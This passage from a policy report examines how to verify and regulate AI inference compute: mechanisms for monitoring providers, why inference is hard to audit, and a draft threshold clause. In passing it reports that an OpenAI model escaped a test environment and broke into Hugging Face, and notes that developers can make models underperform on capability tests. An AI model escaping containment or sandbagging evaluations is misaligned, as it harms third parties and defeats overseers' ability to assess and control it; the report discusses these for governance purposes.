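Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring inference, verifying what providers report, and enforcing limits. At least one major provider already uses the technology behind fifteen of them, including token accounting, rate limits and the signing of tool calls. Ansari estimates that enclaves for inference need another two to three years of integration, and that cryptographic proofs need five to ten years of research. The enclave rating may be slightly pessimistic because the main comparison leaves out Azure's version of OpenAI's service.

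The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, and the check on them was limited. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. In both disagreements, the second rater was more cautious about a mechanism that Ansari had rated deployable. Using the second rater's scores would reduce the number of mechanisms rated deployable from fifteen to thirteen.

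A commercial basis also doesn't make a mechanism trustworthy as evidence. Ansari assesses each mechanism against four kinds of adversary at three levels of capability. The relevant adversary for checking a declared figure is the deployer, the organisation that runs the model. Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and the other three (enclaves, signed tool calls and rate limits) are only partly effective. Most of the seventeen rely on the cooperation of whoever runs the service, and a state can run the service itself.

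Token accounting, which supplies the main input for any estimate of inference compute, is rated inadequate against dishonest deployers, even the least capable. The deployer writes the token records, so a regulator can use them to catch mistakes but needs evidence from chips, cloud companies or recomputation to catch lies.

### Why inference is harder to verify than training

A large training run is usually a single planned job, whereas inference consists of many small jobs that can run almost anywhere. A provider may send a request to whichever region has spare capacity, and some networks split one request among computers in several countries. Ansari notes that many small deployments could together use as much compute as one large cluster without any of them being big enough to attract attention.

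Counting a company's chips doesn't show how much inference it runs, because inference shares hardware with other work. DeepSeek, for example, switches chips from inference to research and training at night. A chip may also serve several customers and models during the same hour. An auditor can compare a training run's total with a plan made in advance, but the amount of inference depends on customer demand.

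Privacy is another obstacle. Recomputing an answer requires the user's prompt, whereas a training audit can usually avoid users' conversations. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement. The law could also vary because a request may start in one country and reach a data centre in another, run by a company based in a third.

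An auditor can limit the intrusion by checking aggregate compute from token counts alone, since text is needed only for the recomputed sample. An enclave could rerun the sampled requests and report only whether they passed. Ansari says enclaves can in principle protect privacy this way, but that no legal framework yet requires them to.

### Open-weight models

Because developers can't see how others use a model once its weights are public, Caparelli Piochi limits budget declarations to services whose providers control the infrastructure. Developers of open-weight models would instead disclose the information in the model card, the document published with a model. The card could describe how the model performs with different inference budgets, but it can't limit what users do.

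Open weights make it easier to check which model a company is serving. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a customer can turn off random sampling, ask an open model a question, and compare the answer with one from a trusted copy. This already works without the company's cooperation, but it shows only how the company handles requests with random sampling turned off.

Large-scale private use would still leave traces in chip purchases and cloud accounts. Doing 10²⁵ FLOP of inference in a year takes about 1,000 H100s at 30% utilisation. Someone running a model for days on a few chips would leave no comparable trace. Ansari concludes that controls on hardware have to replace controls on inference where no network or provider oversees the model.

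### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor working inside a company could rerun samples with the real weights and compare token logs with chip logs without any of this data leaving the premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

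Employee-like access could plausibly include the serving logs, though at OpenAI that would depend on the scope each assessor agreed. There is some precedent for inspecting internal systems. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's agent-monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR's early-2026 reviews of Anthropic also covered sabotage and automated research, which call for different skills from auditing a compute total. Before relying on these assessors, a regulator should make sure their access explicitly covers token logs, chip logs and the means to rerun requests.

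## Setting the threshold and the duties it triggers

A regulator that wants to cover heavy inference has to decide whether to change the training threshold, where to set any new threshold, who must comply, what to require and when to review the rule. On present evidence, the most workable rule keeps the training threshold and adds a second trigger based on the largest inference budget per task. The second trigger should require only notification and testing, because it will cover some systems that pose little danger.

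### Whether to change the training threshold

Erben and colleagues would keep a training compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One option is to set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would have given 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2025, based on the estimate for Grok-3. But developers would find it hard to plan around a threshold that moves when a rival trains a bigger model, and they could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues therefore prefer a permanent expert body that follows the trend continuously, with formal reviews twice a year.

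This approach suits a regulator that wants to monitor frontier models, but it covers a smaller model that works on one task for a week only if the Commission designates it.

A lower threshold would automatically cover smaller models, but it would also cover many that use little compute for inference. Even 10²⁵ FLOP is controversial in the United States. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks objected to that threshold in a draft federal bill, which he attributes to Anthropic. He argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Nobody knows how many models a given threshold will cover. For August 2025 to August 2026, Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007.

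Ord suggests a rule that would cover models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a smaller figure, such as 10²⁴, if later training prepared them for heavy inference. The developer would know before release whether the rule applied, and nobody would have to measure inference. Ord worries that the second condition would add complexity and blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful.

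A bigger problem is that the second part of Ord's rule may no longer distinguish between new models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) noted in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that practically every frontier company had copied the training approach of OpenAI's o1. If most new models have had such training, the rule is close to a plain threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and would treat a model that answers in a minute the same as one that works for days.

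#### Capability instead of compute

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A capability threshold would apply the same rules to equally capable models, while a training-compute threshold can treat them differently if one took less compute to train.

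Erben and colleagues reply that test scores depend on the prompts, that developers can make a model underperform, and that nobody can test a model before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A capability threshold also has to specify an inference budget for the test, so it doesn't avoid the question of inference. Capability tests work better as a second stage, after some simpler figure has been used to decide who must run them.

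#### Companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers at the company level. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on developing or training general AI models. Spending changes more slowly than model design, and legislators can follow it without deciding how to count synthetic data or failed training runs. Rules for the whole company can also deal with risks that don't come from one large model, such as a stolen algorithm or hundreds of small models working together. Ord thinks the secrecy around companies' internal models may strengthen the case for this approach.

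A spending threshold misses firms that get good results cheaply. The sample clause also counts only spending on development, so a company could spend $1 billion running someone else's model and not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the figures and the type of spending could vary. Their approach works well for deciding which companies need general safeguards, such as protection against theft, but less well for finding an unusually capable system at a smaller firm. SB 53's heaviest duties already depend on both the developer's revenue and the model's training compute.

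### Choosing the level

The level of a second trigger depends on how much training the extra inference would have to replace. Suppose the trigger applies to models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and is meant to find those that could perform like a model at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra inference must then replace up to a tenfold increase in training compute. If replacing one order of magnitude of training takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, the model needs about 25 times the ordinary number of tokens, or 250,000 if an ordinary task uses 10,000. The figure is 100,000 tokens if it takes 1 order of magnitude of inference and a million if it takes 2.

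For California, the same starting point would leave two orders of magnitude of training compute to replace. At a trade-off of 1.4, that would take about 6.3 million tokens, and there is little evidence that gains continue that far. It would make more sense for California to apply the second trigger only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The international agreement drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team would stop training runs instead of selecting models for testing, so its thresholds need a different calculation. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for training above 10²² FLOP, and separately prohibit post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

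A model trained with just under 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP if it kept improving up to 100 times the ordinary inference. The lower figure assumes that matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes 100 times the inference, and the higher figure assumes it takes 10 times. To stop models from outperforming one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with ordinary inference, the drafters would have to prohibit training above 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. That is close to the level at which the agreement now requires only approval.

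The limit on post-training would probably reduce this problem, since models seem to need reinforcement learning to use long outputs well. If DeepSeek used 20% of R1's estimated 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for post-training, it used seven times the proposed limit. But we can't tell from one model how little post-training would be enough, and better methods may need less. Ruiloba Portilla considers training limits still useful but doesn't settle how far a safe limit should take inference into account.

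### Whom to bind

Each duty should fall on whoever controls the quantity being measured. The developer controls training compute, and the company that runs the system controls the inference budget. Users of a hosted service can usually choose only among the settings the company offers, so a duty on them would add little.

That division is less clear when a customer builds an agent from another company's model. The provider sees separate requests, while the customer decides how many requests make up a task. For this purpose, the customer is the company that runs the system, and a rule should bind whoever sets the limit on the whole task.

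Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that agents shift much of the risk towards choices made at deployment. They criticise the AI Act for assuming a fairly simple chain from model provider to system provider to deployer. The Act doesn't require providers of models below the systemic-risk level to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on those models. Meyers and colleagues want everyone in the chain to share the information that others need to meet their obligations. For an inference rule, the most important information to share is training compute, because a company that buys access to a model can't tell whether it was trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP unless the developer discloses the figure.

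### Choosing the duty

Caparelli Piochi proposes three duties: declaring the largest reasoning budget per call, testing for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget in use, and logging the model's reasoning in high-risk applications.

Testing would do the most to reveal danger. In Caparelli Piochi's example, evaluators test a cybersecurity agent's model alone at a standard budget, and it scores below the danger level. Once deployed, the same model can run code, look up recently published software flaws and try one attack after another, so the test would miss what the agent can do.

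The main objection is cost. Running 100 test tasks ten times each would cost about $56,000 in input charges if each run resembled the 200-step task on Opus 5 with caching. At METR's limit of $10,000 a run, the same 1,000 runs could cost $10 million. A regulator could accept most tests at smaller budgets and a few at the limit, if the results had clearly stopped improving well below the limit.

Declarations are far less burdensome, but they should cover whole tasks rather than single calls. Logs would help investigators after an incident, but only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Caparelli Piochi treats how closely it does so as an open research question. Logs shouldn't determine whether a system crosses the threshold.

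Heavier duties make more sense after a test has found a dangerous capability. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois's 2026 law adds yearly independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A company covered only because of a large token limit shouldn't have to pay for an audit before a test has found such a capability.

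The timing of a duty can matter as much as the threshold. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. This request suggests that the gap lay in the stages the law covers. If so, a lower compute threshold would not have closed it. A duty based on inference should therefore begin when a company first runs a system at the relevant budget, even internally.

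### A draft clause and three tests

The following clause would supplement the European threshold:

> This section applies to a system if its model took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and its operator lets it process more than 250,000 new tokens on one task. The operator is the person who sets the limit for the whole task. New tokens are those that the system's models read or generate, including in the work of subagents and in discarded attempts, but excluding tokens read from a cache, documents that the user supplies, rejected drafts from speculative decoding, and separate safety checks. A task lasts until the user makes a new request. An instruction to continue is not a new request. Before first running the system at its limit, the operator must notify the regulator and state the limit in tokens and FLOP. Before putting the system to use, the operator must test it for dangerous capabilities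 at that limit. A developer must tell operators how much compute its model took to train.

The three test cases all use a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and the Californian threshold.

| System | Does the clause apply? | Whom it could wrongly cover | Whom it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a limit of 32,000 tokens per reply | No | A version that reads 300,000 tokens of company records to answer a billing question | A customer who splits one dangerous project into 40 requests |
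| Research agent with a limit of a million tokens per task | Yes | An agent that stops improving after 100,000 tokens | An equally capable agent with a limit of 249,000 |
| Open-weight model with no limit | Only to those who run it for long enough | A small firm that builds a harmless long-running agent | Someone who runs it privately |

The chatbot falls outside the clause only because of the definitions. Without the exclusion for users' documents, uploading one long report could bring it under the clause. If a task lasted for a whole conversation, 100 exchanges of 3,000 tokens would do the same. But treating each request as a new task lets a determined customer get 1.28 million tokens of work in 40 pieces. Limits on each customer's total use would address that better.

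The clause counts tokens read as well as tokens written, which matters for the research agent. In the median step of the TraceLab data, about a fifth of the new tokens were output. An agent with that mix would generate roughly 200,000 of its million tokens, so a limit of 250,000 on output alone would not cover it. The clause may also cover an agent that gains nothing from its large budget. Its operator would have to notify and test, but would have no further duties if the results were good.

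The clause works worst for the open-weight model. Its developer sets no limit and so isn't an operator. A small firm that builds on the model might count as an operator, and could struggle to pay for the tests. The regulator could let such firms rely on tests that the developer or a hosting company had published for a similar system at the same or a larger budget.

Private use is much harder to detect. With System B's design, a million tokens in one context take 1.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in about four hours even at 1% utilisation, and no reporting rule will reliably find a run that small. Since a developer can't recall published weights, it should test the model before release at the largest budget a serious user could plausibly afford, and publish the results in the model card.

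### How the figures age

A fixed limit in FLOP becomes looser as attention requires less compute. Suppose the clause allowed 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per task instead of 250,000 tokens. The table shows how much text a model with 50 billion active parameters and System B's layers and attention width could process in one context under that limit.

| Attention design | Tokens allowed by 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
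| Full attention in every layer | 640,000 |
| Full attention in one layer in four | 1.2 million |
| Negligible attention compute | 5 million |

A developer could therefore give the model almost eight times as much text to work with, and possibly make the system more capable, without crossing the limit.

Longer contexts have the opposite effect. With full attention, going from 32,000 tokens to a million multiplies this model's compute by about 270. If people routinely gave it a million tokens of documents, just reading them would exceed the FLOP limit. The same limit could therefore miss efficient agents and cover harmless document tools.

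Limits in tokens don't depend on the attention design, but they also become outdated. Newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens, which is a reason to lower the limit. If other work followed the 8.6-fold drop in tokens that Epoch AI found on FrontierMath over eight months, a task that takes 250,000 tokens today would take about 29,000 eight months from now. But newer models can also usually make good use of more tokens, so long tasks may become ordinary and the limit may have to rise.

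No automatic formula can balance these changes, so a review should track several figures:

- the tokens and FLOP used in typical and very large tasks, with input and output separate;
- the trade-off between training and inference, measured repeatedly for models with similar training compute;
- the budget at which extra tokens stop helping, for several kinds of task;
- the number of models and systems above each threshold;
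- the share of notified systems in which tests find a dangerous capability.

The last figure shows whether the rule covers the models it should. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold if evaluations kept finding little risk. They would also consider whether society had developed better defences and whether the regulator had enough staff to assess the models covered by the rule.

There is too little public data for some of these measurements, so a regulator would probably have to commission tests that run the same models at steadily larger budgets. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest that authorities pay for their own experiments on training efficiency.

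They estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a training threshold meant to last six months has to allow for about a doubling. They advise regulators to publish expected ranges for future thresholds so that developers can plan training runs, which can take two to six months. An annual review of a token limit would probably be too slow.

### What can change without new legislation

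The European Commission could use a delegated act to change the 10²⁵ figure or add a threshold that accounts for inference, and could designate individual models in the meantime. Caparelli Piochi's three duties could become technical annexes to the Code of Practice, though that wouldn't bring any new models into the systemic-risk group.

The Commission could therefore achieve most of the draft clause's effect when one company both develops and runs a model. Binding a company that only runs someone else's model would probably require new legislation, because Article 51 classifies models and the duties that follow fall on their providers. Meyers and colleagues note that agents do not fit neatly into either the Act's category for general-purpose models or its category for high-risk systems.

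California's officials can't change the threshold themselves. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but the bill's supporters dropped that provision to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Instead, the Department of Technology will make recommendations in annual reports, the first due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

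The department must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It could recommend adding an inference budget to the first, but the other two describe companies that train models, so a duty on companies that only run them would go beyond the definitions it has to review. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also requires the department to take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. New York and Illinois use California's 10²⁶ figure, so if California alone changed it, the three states would no longer share a threshold.

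Separate state recommendations from November 2026 would count some inference. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which includes running models as research agents. Independent auditors would also test models. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding and need legislative approval. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026.
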